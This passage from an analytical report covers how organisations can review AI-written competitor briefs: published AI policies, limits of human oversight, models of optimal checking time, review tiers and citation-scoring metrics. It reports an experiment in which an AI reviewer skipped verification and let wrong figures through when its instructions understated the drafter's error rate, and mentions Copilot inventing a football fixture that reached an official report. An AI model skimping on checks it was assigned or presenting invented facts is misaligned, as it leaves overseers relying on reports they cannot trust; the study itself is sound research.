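### Policies that organisations have published

Organisations that write their own rules differ on who is responsible and what that person has to do. Of the three examples in the table, BARC, a research and advisory firm that covers data and AI, is the closest to competitor and market work. The Illinois ARDC, which regulates the state's lawyers, offers a template policy for a fictional firm called ACME. DeLaCerda wrote the third as an Air Force lawyer, but it is a personal proposal and has not been adopted as policy.

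| | BARC's *AI and Generative AI Policy Statement* | Illinois ARDC template | DeLaCerda's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible | BARC's analysts, for every published insight | The member of staff who used the tool | A person must verify the text, but this need not be the signer |
| What the writer must cite | No citation rule; analysts must fact-check AI research thoroughly | The review clause warns of invented cases and requires a check of all output | Each piece of AI-generated information, naming the tool |
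| What the organisation discloses | How AI supports its work | Its AI practices, in a notice to clients | AI use, in a prominent statement on the document |

None of the three requires a recorded sign-off on a specific version. BARC comes close by refusing to release any output "as is" without an analyst's review, but its statement doesn't explain how anyone could later show that the review took place. DeLaCerda deliberately asks for verification "by a human", because in the military one officer often drafts a document that another signs. This wording is realistic about how large organisations work, but it also allows the signer and the drafter each to assume that the other did the checking.

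Naming the AI tool is also different from citing a source. A note that Copilot supplied the West Ham fixture would have been accurate, even though the fixture did not exist. DeLaCerda says in a footnote that authors who can't find an outside source for a generated statement can't verify it and should leave it out. Following that advice would improve a competitor brief more than including the disclosure statement would.

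Unlike the other two templates, the Illinois ARDC template allows an exception to human review. When a firm uses AI on a body of documents too large for people to check, and full review would defeat the purpose, the managing partner may waive the review case by case if the client gives informed consent in writing. This seems more honest than requiring meticulous review of every output when people know that isn't possible.

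US intelligence agencies had stricter rules for tracing claims to their sources long before generative AI. Intelligence Community Directive 206, first issued in 2007 and revised in 2015, requires analysts to cite sources, normally in endnotes, for the significant information behind their judgements. They must also describe anything that affects a source's quality or credibility, and summarise the strengths and weaknesses of the sources as a whole. A companion directive, ICD 203, requires them to distinguish the underlying information from their own assumptions and judgements.

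Both directives would have helped in Birmingham. An endnote reading "Copilot" would have shown commanders how little evidence there was for the West Ham match. The figure of 5,000 Dutch officers, which the chief constable later called a professional assumption, would have had to be labeled as an assumption. Competitor analysts could easily adopt most of these requirements. Describing source quality would be particularly useful to them, since they often have to work from a rival's marketing, and an ordinary citation makes a press release look the same as an audited account.

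### Responsibility without the means to find errors

All these arrangements assume that the responsible person can find the errors. Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies and argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight that the policies require. Green also argued that the policies make flawed algorithms seem safe and let agencies and vendors shift accountability onto the staff who operate the algorithms. Madeleine Elish had earlier called a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash.

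A company can easily put a manager in the same position. The OpenAI reports that Fan and colleagues tested averaged about 109 claim-source pairs each. A manager with 40 minutes to approve one would have about 22 seconds per pair, including the time to open the page, so the signature would protect whoever set the deadline more than it would protect the reader.

The best reply is that reviewing a cited summary differs from the tasks Green studied. Many government algorithms produce a score, such as the risk that a defendant will reoffend, and an official who doubts the score has nothing to compare it with. A reviewer with a traceable citation can compare a sentence with the passage it cites. Reviewers can therefore find many commission errors in principle, though how many they actually find is a separate question. The reply doesn't apply to omissions, because reviewers can't use citations to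 find a source that the summary left out.

Human sign-off also fails when the reviewer lacks time, subject knowledge or the power to refuse. Green would require institutions to justify using an algorithm, and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, before relying on either. For competitor briefs, this would mean testing whether reviewers find errors before treating their approval as a safeguard. An organisation unwilling to run that test should at least not blame reviewers for errors they miss.

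The law tends to single out individuals less than Green's argument might suggest. Air Canada paid the damages in *Moffatt*, and under Article 50(4) a company can hold editorial responsibility itself. Courts treat lawyers more harshly, but unlike many junior analysts, a lawyer usually controls the document and can refuse to sign it.

### Limiting what reaches reviewers

Naito (2026) argues in *Flow-by-Flow* that review is only real while V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of documents arriving in a period, L is the time a proper review of one takes, and C is the reviewers' available time. For example, a team with 30 hours a week can review ten briefs that take three hours each. If 15 arrive, either five go unreviewed or each gets only two hours.

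Hiring more reviewers delays overload less than one might expect. If the workload grows by a constant proportion g each year and capacity stays fixed at s times the initial workload, overload arrives after ln(s)/ln(1 + g) years. At 30% annual growth, doubling the number of reviewers postpones overload by only 2.6 years. Slowing the growth helps more. Naito also cites research on patent examiners who had fewer hours per application after being promoted. They searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

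Naito's solution controls how much enters review without judging whether any of it is correct. An AI making that judgement could hallucinate, and people making it would use up the time the system is meant to save. Instead, the system scores each document on things a computer can count, such as length and number of references. It divides each count by the median for the field, ignores anything below the median, and multiplies the rest together. With equal weights of one, a document at twice the median on three counts scores 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. The system also caps the total hours of review in each period. People who submit unusually heavy documents, or too many of them, must wait longer, and they can't easily use money to avoid the wait.

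This design is theoretical, and nobody has tested the score against real review times. In Naito's simulation, which used assumed ranges for the main quantities, the design delayed overload by a median of three years compared with adding review capacity alone. Most simulated cases lost that advantage if the effect on workload faded within about six years.

Naito intends the design for patent offices, courts and academic journals, which can't control how many people submit. A company has little use for the waiting times and scores because it can tell its strategy team to request fewer or shorter briefs. A cap also doesn't find errors by itself. Naito accepts that someone still has to judge the content of whatever gets through, and the cap is meant to leave reviewers enough time to do so. But the inequality applies to a company as much as to a patent office, so a policy requiring sign-off on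 every brief is incomplete until someone has multiplied the number of briefs by the hours each one takes to review.

A company can also control where AI text goes without judging its content. BARC prohibits automated replies to clients' questions, regardless of quality, and Article 50(4) depends on whether a text reaches the public. Such rules are clear and easy to apply, but they don't prevent errors in internal text. A board could still cut prices because of a mistaken brief.

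## Deciding which summaries to check and how thoroughly

A company that can't check every summary line by line should base the level of review for each one on how much harm an uncaught error would do, how easily the company could reverse a decision based on the summary, who will read it, and how often summaries of this kind are wrong.

Existing rules use several of these. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's IMDA, a government agency, covers AI systems that act on a company's behalf, but most of its reasoning also applies to summaries. It separates the factors that make a mistake more damaging from those that make one more likely. An agent that makes payments has less room for error than one that summarises internal meetings. Reversibility also matters. An agent can easily reschedule a meeting it booked wrongly, but it can't take back an email to an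 outside party, so IMDA lists sending communications among the irreversible actions that may need a person's approval first.

FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026) says US brokers need advance approval for retail communications but have more latitude over correspondence with 25 or fewer retail customers and communications that go only to institutional investors. The draft AQuA Book's *Proportionality* chapter, part of the UK government's guidance on checking analysis, says assurance should be proportionate to an analysis's potential effect, size and complexity.

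This is sensible advice, but it doesn't tell a manager whether a brief deserves five minutes or an hour.

### How long a check should last

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, offers a simple model that does give an answer in minutes. It uses four quantities:

- q is the chance that a draft is defective, meaning that it contains an error its owner would send back.
- κ (kappa) is the average number of minutes it takes to find a defect that is there.
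- R is the number of minutes it takes to repair a defect once someone has found it.
- c is the number of minutes the defect costs later if it escapes.

In the model, checking is a search with diminishing returns. A reviewer who checks for t minutes has a 1 − e^(−t/κ) chance of finding a given defect. If κ is 5, the reviewer finds 63% of defects within 5 minutes, 86% within 10 and 95% within 15.

The expected total cost of a draft is then the checking time, plus q times the cost of a defect, which is R if the reviewer finds it and c if not. Checking is worthwhile as long as another minute of it saves more than a minute later. At the start, each minute saves q(c − R)/κ minutes on average. This is more than one only when q exceeds a threshold:

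q† = κ/(c − R)

Below q†, the reviewer should not check the summary. Above it, each further minute of checking saves less, and the saving per minute falls to one after κ ln(q/q†) minutes, where ln is the natural logarithm.

Lijo gives an example with κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, so an escaped defect takes ten hours to fix. The threshold is 5/590, or about 0.85%. If 10% of drafts are defective, the best check lasts about 12 minutes. If an escaped defect takes 6,000 minutes to fix instead, the best check lasts about 24 minutes.

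In this example, raising the stakes tenfold therefore only doubles the checking time that is justified, because reviewers find so little in the later minutes. Managers rarely know c precisely, but a guess that is wrong by a factor of two changes the recommended time here by only about three and a half minutes.

Reversibility and readership both affect c in the formula. Suppose the company with the Northfield brief tries a lower price in one region for a month. If the brief is wrong, the company restores the old price and loses a month's margin there. If the same error reaches several hundred buyers in a sales sheet, someone has to withdraw the sheet, contact the buyers and possibly answer a complaint from Northfield.

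Under the formula, a better drafting model shortens the best check but doesn't make the released drafts more accurate. While q stays above the threshold, the share of drafts that go out with a defect is q†, however good the model is. If the defect rate falls from 10% to 1%, the best check shrinks from 12 minutes to less than one, and 0.85% of drafts still go out with a defect.

Easier checking saves time and lets fewer defective drafts through. If traceable citations cut κ from five minutes to two, the best check at a 10% defect rate takes about seven minutes instead of 12, and only 0.34% of drafts go out with a defect. This is a good reason to require citations even from a model that rarely errs, although Lijo has not tested this prediction.

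### The break-even cost of a defect

Before deciding how to check AI summaries, an organisation might ask whether they still save time after accounting for their errors. Lijo answers this with a break-even defect cost, which is the time saved per task divided by the extra defects per task. If a tool saves 18 minutes per task and lets through three extra defects per hundred tasks, the break-even cost is 18/0.03, or 600 minutes. The tool therefore saves time overall only if a defect takes less than ten hours to deal with.

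This calculation needs only timings and an independent audit of finished work, both with and without the tool, so it doesn't depend on the checking model. The audit has to cover work done without the tool because people also make mistakes when they write briefs by hand. The result can be unfavorable to the tool. Lijo puts the break-even point at about 48 minutes for Boston Consulting Group consultants using GPT-4 on a task chosen because the model handled it badly.

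Reviewing AI drafts can take less time on average than working by hand and still make tasks wait longer. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models a team that either does tasks by hand, at an hour each, or reviews AI drafts, at an average of 51 minutes including later corrections. A few drafts come back needing hours of work and hold up everything behind them. In the paper's example, tasks wait longer with AI drafts unless the team would be busy more than about 76% of the time working by hand. A strategy team with quiet weeks and fixed board dates could easily be worse off with AI drafts.

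### Trusting the drafter too much

The reviewer doesn't know q, the share of drafts that are defective, and has to act on a belief about it. Suppose 10% of drafts are defective, but the reviewer believes only 1% are. With the numbers from Lijo's example, the reviewer will stop after about 50 seconds. The recorded review time is then roughly 12 minutes shorter per brief than if the reviewer had known the true rate, but 8.5% of briefs go out with a defect instead of 0.85%. The organisation loses about 46 minutes per brief to those extra defects, for a net loss of about 34 minutes.

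In general, a reviewer who underestimates the defect rate by a factor of m adds κ(m − 1 − ln m) minutes to the total cost of each draft, provided q is more than m times the threshold. Overestimating the rate by a factor of ten adds only about seven minutes in the same example. Someone unsure how good a tool is should therefore assume it is worse than it looks. But a manager who measures only turnaround time will tend to reward whoever checks least.

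People do seem to behave this way, at least in simple visual tasks. In an experiment from *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, participants searched images for target letters with help from boxes drawn by a mock AI model. As the boxes became more accurate, participants grew more likely to accept one drawn around the wrong letter. Those who overestimated the model's accuracy did much worse at finding targets it had missed.

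### How many clean drafts would justify stopping

An organisation can stop checking once the defect rate q is below q†, but it needs evidence for that. If the true defect rate were 0.85%, the chance of seeing k clean drafts in a row would be (1 − 0.0085)^k, which drops below 5% at 352 drafts. So with the numbers above, Lijo calculates that a team needs to check 352 drafts and find no defects before it can be 95% confident that checking is no longer worthwhile. The number of drafts needed is approximately 3/q†.

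A team that produces ten briefs a week would need 35 weeks to complete the count. The vendor may well have replaced the model by then, and the count would have to start again. The drafts must also all be of the same kind, since a clean record on price lists is weak evidence that estimates of market size are reliable. The checks used for the count need to be more thorough than usual, because the 12-minute check in the example finds only about 92% of defects.

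The number of clean drafts needed depends heavily on the stakes. If an escaped defect wastes one hour, q† is 10% and 29 clean drafts are enough. If it wastes 6,000 minutes, about 3,600 are needed. Within a month or two, most organisations could collect enough clean drafts of low-stakes briefs to stop reviewing them, but few will ever produce enough similar board papers to stop reviewing those.

### An experiment with AI reviewers and company filings

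Lijo tested parts of the model on a task close to competitor research. Each brief gave the revenue, net income and operating margin of three companies for the quarter ending 30 June 2026, nine figures in all. The figures came from quarterly filings made to the US securities regulator after the AI models' training data were collected, so no model could have memorised them.

The reviewer, Anthropic's AI model Claude Sonnet 5.5, could look up one line of one company's accounts at a time, and nine lookups covered the whole brief. Under its instructions, each lookup counted as three minutes and each error that got through counted as ten hours. A full check therefore took 27 minutes and saved time on average when the defect rate was above 4.5% (27/600). Some drafts contained one planted error, such as a figure from an old period, transposed digits or a number belonging to another company. Lijo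 fixed the hypotheses and the analysis before the main run of 540 sessions.

When the instructions gave the true defect rate, the reviewer checked more as the rate rose. In 96% of reviews it looked up either none or all nine of the figures, whereas the model predicts a gradual increase. At a 2% defect rate, it checked nothing in three quarters of reviews. At 5%, it checked everything in just over half, and at 10% and above it checked everything in all of them.

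In another part of the experiment, 30% of the drafts were defective, but the instructions gave the rate as 3%. The reviewer made no lookups in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. No brief went out with a wrong figure when the instructions gave the true rate. By the time values in the instructions, understating the rate saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but added 135 minutes in escaped errors.

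The reviewer corrected the wrong figure whenever it looked up a line that exposed it, so it had not become worse at recognising errors. All the escaped errors came from reviews that never opened the relevant line. A warning to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer described the 3% figure as unverified and then checked nothing, and 17.5% of briefs still went out wrong. Organisations that use AI reviewers should therefore probably leave claims about the drafter's record out of the instructions.

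One result of the experiment favours less checking. The drafting model, Claude Haiku 5.5, made no errors of its own in 140 briefs. Given the stakes set in the instructions, about 67 error-free briefs would have been enough to justify skipping review. Having Sonnet check Haiku's drafts cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long as having Sonnet write the briefs alone, with no errors either way. But copying nine figures from known filings is much easier than summarising a market from scattered sources, so this record doesn't apply to ordinary competitor briefs.

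### Where the model could mislead

These findings concern one AI reviewer that knew how much each lookup and each error would count against it. Human reviewers rarely know either, and Lijo says the experiment provides no direct evidence about people. The planted errors may also have been easier to find than natural ones. Several of the model's other assumptions matter more in practice than its exact formula.

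The formula allows for only one error per draft. The Northfield brief has 20 claims that need a source, and if each has a 2% chance of being wrong, the brief will contain about 0.4 errors on average. The formula still works if q stands for the expected number of errors, as long as each error is equally harmful and equally easy to find. The best check then takes about 19 minutes. Errors also often come in groups, as when a model reads several figures from the wrong column, so a reviewer who finds one should look harder for others.

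The returns from checking may not diminish logarithmically. When Lijo tried other detection curves, the logarithmic formula failed, but excessive trust still never made the work slower or better. A reviewer who opens the cited sources in no particular order has roughly the same chance of finding an error in each. It is then best to check either everything or nothing, and a full check lasting L minutes is worthwhile when q exceeds L/(c − R). If opening all 20 of the Northfield brief's sources takes 40 minutes and a missed error wastes ten hours, the full check is worthwhile when more than about 7% of such briefs are defective. A partial check makes more sense when the reviewer can guess which claims are risky. Lijo's AI reviewer apparently could, since its first lookup checked the incorrect figure twice as often as chance would predict.

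People may find complete passes more natural anyway. In *A test of economic models of stopping policy in visual search*, Drury and Chi (1995) had ten students inspect circuit boards under different defect rates and costs. The students stopped after one or two complete scans, and when they were looking for a single fault, only the type of fault affected how long they searched. The study was small and the task was visual, but it suggests that reviewers will follow an instruction to open every cited source more reliably than one to spend 24 minutes checking.

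Some errors also remain however long the reviewer looks. Bartolucci and Vivo use a model of queues to derive nearly the same logarithmic rule as Lijo, but in their model detection levels off below 100%. Omissions are the obvious example in a market brief. Finding a missing competitor requires a different kind of check, such as an independent search or a reader who knows the market.

Lijo's model also assumes that a reviewer's skill doesn't depend on how common errors are. Research on visual search casts doubt on this. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that people become much less willing to report a target when targets are rare. In some earlier experiments, the share of targets people missed rose from 10% to 30–40% simply because targets were rarer. Professional searchers such as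 radiologists showed no reliable advantage over novices. The size of the effect is uncertain because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts. The effect was also stronger when people were told after each image whether they were right, and office reviewers seldom get such feedback. If the effect carries over to text, a reviewer who is unsure whether a source supports a claim will be more inclined to pass it after a long run of good drafts. Reviewers could then miss a larger share of the remaining errors as the AI model improves.

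The least realistic assumption seems to be that reviewers weigh the full consequences of a missed error, which often fall on someone else. In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) show mathematically that workers can rationally delegate too much and check too little when their incentives differ from the institution's. Lijo's formula gives the same result. If an error wastes ten hours of the company's time but only one of the reviewer's, the reviewer's personal threshold for checking is 10% instead of 0.85%, and a draft with a 10% chance of being wrong gets no check.

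A heavy workload also raises the threshold for checking. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, time spent on one draft delays all the others, so busy reviewers rationally let more drafts through unread. When risky drafts became more common in their worked example, the threshold rose from an 11% chance of error to 33%, so checking became more selective when there were more errors to find. For both reasons, organisations should set the level of review in advance rather than leave it to whoever has the draft.

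### Four levels of review

The costs in this table are illustrative. The times come from Lijo's formula with κ = 5, R = 10 and a 10% defect rate. A long brief will need more time.

| Level and use | Cost of an escaped error | Checking time | What the review demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Private exploration: one person getting to know a market | 1 hour | None | No sign-off. The user treats every claim as unchecked and does not pass the text on. |
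| 2. Working use: a team decision that is easy to change | 10 hours | 12 minutes | The person sharing the brief opens the source of every claim the decision depends on, and marks the rest as unchecked. |
| 3. Strategic use: a decision that would be expensive to change | 100 hours | 24 minutes | Someone who did not prepare the brief opens every cited source, follows decisive figures back to whoever produced them and looks for missing conditions. A named person signs off the version. |
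| 4. Publication, or a decision that nobody can undo | 1,000 hours | 35 minutes | Everything in level 3, by a reviewer who knows the market. The organisation keeps the evidence for every claim on file, and the person signing has the power to stop the release. |

Each summary should be checked at the highest level that any of the questions gives. An easily reversed price trial belongs at level 2, but a press release about it belongs at level 4. An acquisition also belongs at level 4, even if only five directors read the brief. Summaries that are often wrong, such as those that combine many documents, should move up a level. A long clean record can justify moving down from level 2 or 3, but not from level 4, where the formula would require about 36,000 clean drafts.

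Review times rise more slowly than the demands on reviewers because extra time isn't the main difference between the levels. A level 3 reviewer comes to the text fresh and must look for what is missing, and the formula includes neither of these. Independent review also takes extra work, since a second person has to learn what the brief is about. The AQuA Book draft accepts this and lets the assurer's independence from the analyst vary with the importance of the work.

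Most work can probably stay at the lower levels. IMDA describes how Dayos, a company that automates business software, sorted its internal IT requests by severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically oversee each step. About 60% went to a tier that an AI agent handles alone, 30% to one where an engineer approves each action, and 10% to one that the agent may not work on. A reviewer still audits a sample of the lowest tier every two weeks. The case study reports savings on software licences but no error rates, so it is a useful example but doesn't prove that the tiers work.

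Sampling matters even for level 1 summaries because their text can end up in other documents. The West Midlands intelligence manager's question to Copilot was, in effect, private exploration, but the answer ended up in an official report. The level of review therefore has to match how the material is used. Anyone who forwards a level 1 summary, or copies a single figure from it into a board paper, needs to have that material checked at the new level first. The Northfield brief would need a level 3 review for the board and a level 4 review for the sales sheet, which would have to state that the price cut applies only to new customers before a buyer saw it.

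## Requiring citations and measuring their completeness

A level 3 or level 4 reviewer opens every cited source, but this does little good if half the claims in a brief have no citation. Before anyone runs the tool, an organisation needs a rule about which claims must carry a citation and what the citation must point to. It also needs a way to measure how fully a brief follows that rule. The same brief can score 60% or 83% depending on choices about how to count, which people who quote such scores seldom mention.

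### Which claims need a source

Developers of research agents have had to write down which sentences need a citation, because a model has to apply the rule. *DEEPRUBRIC* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method in which a second model decides whether each uncited sentence should have had a source. Its instructions require a source for concrete factual claims, empirical results, numbers, comparisons and attributions, but not for introductory phrases, transitions, restatements of the question or summaries of claims that already have citations. *On the Evaluation of Machine-Generated Reports* (Mayfield, McNamee and colleagues, 2024) makes nearly the same exemptions, and adds background that only repeats what the person requesting the report already said.

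With quotations and dated events added, this works for competitor briefs too. The examples in the table are invented.

| Kind of claim | Example | What the citation must point to |
|---|---|---|
| Figure | Northfield's revenue grew 8% last year | The sentence or table row with the figure, its unit and its period |
| Comparison | Northfield is cheaper than we are | A source for each price, on the same date and terms |
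| Quotation | Northfield's chief executive called the market "crowded" | The passage containing the words |
| Attribution | Analysts expect Northfield to enter Poland | The note in which a named analyst says so |
| Dated event | Northfield closed its Leeds office in May | The announcement or a public record |
| Absence | Northfield does not publish its renewal rate | A note of where someone looked, and when |

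People tend to forget the last row, which covers statements that information does not exist. Such a statement can be useful to a board, but a model can also produce one after a poor search, and the reviewer has no source page to check it against.

A calculated figure needs a source for each input. The PwC percentage described earlier had a citation for the investment but none for the fee income. An inference, such as the conclusion that Northfield is abandoning small customers, does not need an outside source that states it, but the brief should label it as a judgement and identify the cited claims behind it.

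*DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for research reports, also exempts common knowledge from needing a citation. That is risky in competitor work, because what everyone on a sales team knows about a rival may be two years out of date. A company should probably require a source for any specific claim about a competitor, however familiar it sounds.

### How exact the reference must be

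Mayfield and colleagues' framework allows a citation to point to a whole document, a passage, a paragraph or a sentence, and their examples cite whole documents. Citing a whole document may be enough for software that can read a long filing in seconds, but a person needs a traceable citation and, ideally, a copy of the passage beside the claim.

Patel, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) ran into the same difficulty in *DeepScholar-Bench*, which compared AI-written reviews of earlier research with ones from published papers. They could score the AI text automatically because they had the snippets that the systems had used. The human-written reviews cited whole papers, and an automatic check against titles and abstracts underestimated how well those sources supported the text, so they had to check a small sample by hand instead.

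Some scoring rules accept much less than a passage. The automated judge in *AstaBench* (Bragg and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for scientific AI agents, uses quotations when it has them. If it has only a title, it must count the reference as supporting when the title suggests that the paper is probably relevant. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) explains that such references earn half credit, and that copyright sometimes keeps the text from the system being tested. This is a fair compromise for ranking research tools, but in a market brief it would reward a list of plausible titles like the one EY published.

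The brief should cite a primary source, meaning whoever first produced the information, for any figure, quotation or event on which the decision depends. A reputable news report is usually enough for background. When no primary source is available, as with the revenue of a private company, the brief should state who made the estimate it uses and how they made it.

Citation scores don't measure whether the cited sources are truthful. Mayfield and colleagues assume that they are and treat checking them as a separate task, so a citation that accurately reflects the *Financial IT* post would get a full score. The review record therefore needs a separate column for source type.

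The last part of the rule is to save a dated copy of each source, because linked pages can change and companies update their price pages without notice. Han and colleagues include the share of references that still open among their scores, and count removed pages, paywalls and CAPTCHAs as failures. When two evaluators checked 100 claims from AI reports for them, 82 were supported and five were not. The evaluators presumably could not open the sources for the other 13. Saving a dated copy avoids most of these problems and also provides the documentary evidence that British advertisers must hold anyway. Licences for paid databases may limit what a company can store, in which case it can save the relevant passage and the document's reference number instead.

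### Citing during or after writing

For most high-stakes work, Saxena and colleagues recommended adding citations after writing the text, because this method found far more of the references. Results from two other systems suggest that how a system handles a claim with no good source matters at least as much as when it adds citations.

OpenScholar, an open-source system for answering scientific questions, drafts an answer, revises it and then checks the citations. According to Patel and colleagues, this last step adds citations where statements need them but never removes content. A statement that no document supports therefore stays in the text, with or without a citation to the closest match.

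*Wyvern* (Motetti, Guandalino and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches. One agent adds citations as it writes each section. Other agents then split every paragraph into small claims and compare each with the sources cited in that paragraph. Another agent rewords failed claims that are only imprecise and deletes the rest. Wyvern achieved up to 2.3 times the citation recall of the systems it was compared with, but those systems also search and write differently, so the final check may not account for all of the improvement.

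Wyvern's check has two gaps that a human reviewer should know about. It first compares each claim with a summary of the source and uses the full text only if the claim fails, so a claim that repeats a mistake in the summary can pass. Because all the claims in a paragraph share its references, a claim can also pass when the reference beside it is the wrong one.

For a competitor brief, it seems best to have the model cite supplied passages as it writes, and then to check every claim with permission to delete any that lack support. That permission matters most, because requiring a citation for every claim while forbidding cuts encourages citing sources that merely look close enough.

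### Coverage, recall and precision

"Citation completeness" has no standard definition. Hwang and colleagues compare 12 benchmarks for long research reports, eight of which measure both citation recall and citation precision, but the names and details vary. Patel and colleagues use "claim coverage" for what most of these benchmarks call citation recall. Han and colleagues use "evidence coverage" for a different measure, the share of all claims, including those that need no source, for which the report offers a source.

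A workable definition of completeness is the requirement that every claim needing a source has one that supports it. Two numbers show how nearly a brief meets it, and a third describes the citations themselves:

- Citation coverage = claims with at least one citation ÷ claims needing a source
- Citation recall = claims fully supported by their citations ÷ claims needing a source
- Citation precision = citations that support their claim ÷ all citations

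Anyone can measure coverage in a few minutes without opening a link, but invented references count towards it as much as real ones. Measuring recall and precision requires reading the sources. Recall cannot exceed coverage, because a claim with no citation has nothing to support it.

Citation recall and precision come from research on AI search engines and chatbots. In 2021, Hannah Rashkin and colleagues at Google proposed testing whether a reader would agree that, according to the source, a statement is true. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, had people apply this test to AI search engines and calculated recall and precision from their judgements. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) introduced the ALCE benchmark in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*. *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via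 Fine-grained Rewards* (2024) summarises ALCE's definition of recall as the percentage of sentences that follow from the passages they cite, and of precision as the percentage of citations that help to support a sentence.

### Scoring the Northfield brief

The Northfield brief has 20 claims that need a source. A reviewer opens every citation and gets these results:

| Claims | Number | Citations | Full support | Partial support | No support |
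|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully supported | 12 | 14 | 12 | 0 | 2 |
| Cited but not fully supported | 4 | 6 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Not cited | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 20 | 20 | 12 | 2 | 6 |

The total of 20 citations matches the number of claims only by coincidence.

Of the brief's 20 claims, 16 have citations, so coverage is 80%. Only 12 have citations that support them, so recall is 60%. Among the cited claims alone, 12 of 16, or 75%, are supported. The four cited claims that aren't supported are the most dangerous in the brief, because a board member skimming it would notice only the four with no citation at all.

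Precision depends on how to count the two citations that only partly support their claims. Hwang and colleagues count partial and full support alike, which gives 14/20, or 70%. Liu, Zhang and Liang count partial support only when a claim's citations together fully support it and no single citation does, as when one document gives Northfield's old price and another gives its new one. Gao and colleagues also give a citation no credit unless its claim is fully supported. Neither of the partly supported Northfield claims is fully supported by its citations together, so precision under either stricter rule is 12/20, or 60%.

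The strict rule suits a company better because a partly supported claim about a competitor's price is not much use, and a reviewer has to fix the sentence either way.

The three scores also show what work remains. Someone has to look for sources for the four uncited claims, and correct, re-source or delete the four that are cited but unsupported. The two stray citations on supported claims only waste the next reader's time. A single combined score would hide these differences from a person preparing a board paper, who needs to know which sentences are wrong. Zhu and colleagues use a combined score for training, the harmonic mean of recall and precision for each claim, which makes sense because training requires a single number to optimize.

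### Choices that move the score

Recall can depend on whether whole sentences or smaller claims are scored. If the brief puts its 20 claims into ten sentences of two claims each, and a sentence passes only when both its claims are supported, between two and six sentences pass. Recall could be anywhere from 20% to 60%, depending only on how the model grouped its facts. Motetti and colleagues score small claims to avoid cases of partial support. In other benchmarks, a "claim" may still be a whole sentence, as in *AstaBench*, whose instructions produce one "claim" for each sentence.

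The number of claims counted in a text depends on who or what does the counting. In Han and colleagues' tests, human annotators found about 7.2 claims per paragraph. In the same text, GPT-5.2 found 7.9 when it processed ten sentences at a time, and the cheaper GPT-5-mini found 5.2 when it processed 20. A company tracking its scores over time should therefore keep the same counting method, because a change in method may look like a change in quality.

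Benchmarks treat uncited text in at least four ways when scoring citations. According to Han and colleagues, DeepResearch Bench ignores uncited sentences, so a report with a single well-supported citation could score 100%. ResearcherBench counts uncited claims as ungrounded. Zhu and colleagues' judge gives an uncited claim zero if it needs a source and full marks if it doesn't, so transitions and headings can raise the average. Mayfield and colleagues leave sentences that need no citation out of the score.

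Han and colleagues' own method has a less obvious gap, which is that its main accuracy score, "claim factuality", leaves out factual claims with no source. The method sorts claims into six types. Three have a source somewhere in the report, and two need no source. The sixth consists of factual claims with no source anywhere in the report, such as an unsupported statement that a new solar panel can withstand a hurricane. Claim factuality is the share of the first three types that the sources support. Claims of the sixth type lower only the separate score for evidence coverage, although they are the ones a reader would most want to know about.

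Writers often use one citation for several sentences. In the reports that Han and colleagues examined, only 62.5% of the claims that could be traced to a source had their own citation. The others relied on a citation elsewhere in the text. The researchers' software traces these claims back to the sentence they depend on, which raises the share it can check to about 91%.

Under Patel and colleagues' simpler rule, a sentence passes if the sources cited in it or in an adjacent sentence fully support it. When they varied how far away a citation could be, from zero to five sentences, every system's score rose with the distance. They warn that readers find it hard to connect a claim with a citation several sentences away. For a business brief, the sensible rule is to give each claim its own citation unless the layout makes a shared source obvious, as in a table taken from one filing.

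*MAVIS* (2025), a benchmark for answers that draw on images as well as text, gives a partly supported sentence half a point towards recall. Zhu and colleagues also give half a point for partial support. Their judge's definition of full support is loose, requiring only that the source support most of the information in the statement. A claim with the right company, product and month but the wrong percentage might therefore come close to passing.

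The next table applies some of these choices to the Northfield brief. It assumes that two of the four uncited claims are next to a citation that fully supports them, and that the brief also contains ten sentences that need no source.

| Rule | Calculation | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| All claims needing a source, own citations, full support only | 12/20 | 60% |
| Half a point for partial support | 13/20 | 65% |
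| Neighbouring citations count | 14/20 | 70% |
| Sentences needing no source count as correct | 22/30 | 73% |
| Uncited claims ignored | 12/16 | 75% |
| Neighbouring citations count, half points for partial support, remaining uncited claims ignored | 15/18 | 83% |

The text of the brief is the same in every row. Buyers should ask which of these rules produced a vendor's advertised citation score. A company would do best to use the first rule consistently for its own scores.

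### What 98% accuracy leaves

A tool that gets nearly every claim right can still produce many briefs that contain an error. If an improved tool gets 98% of claims right and errors are independent, the chance that all 20 claims in a brief are right is 0.98^20, or about 67%, so about one brief in three would contain at least one error. For a report with 109 claims, the chance of no errors is about 11%. The tool would have to get about 99.7% of claims right for a 20-claim brief to have a 95% chance of being entirely right.

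In practice, errors often cluster, which makes clean briefs more common and bad ones worse. With 20 claims per brief and an average accuracy of 98%, 98% of briefs would be clean if the claims in each were all right or all wrong, but only 60% would be if no brief had more than one error. A reviewer who looks only at average accuracy would see no cause for concern in either case.

A score from one brief is also a poor estimate of how good the tool is. If we treat the 20 Northfield claims as a random sample, a recall of 60% is compatible with a true rate from about 39% to 78%. Comparing two tools requires many briefs.

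### Required facts

The claim that Northfield has cut its price is among the 12 fully supported ones, even though the brief doesn't say that the cut applies only to new customers. The usual test is only whether the source contains what the sentence states, and it does. A very strict judge might call the support partial, because an unqualified price cut suggests a cut for everyone.

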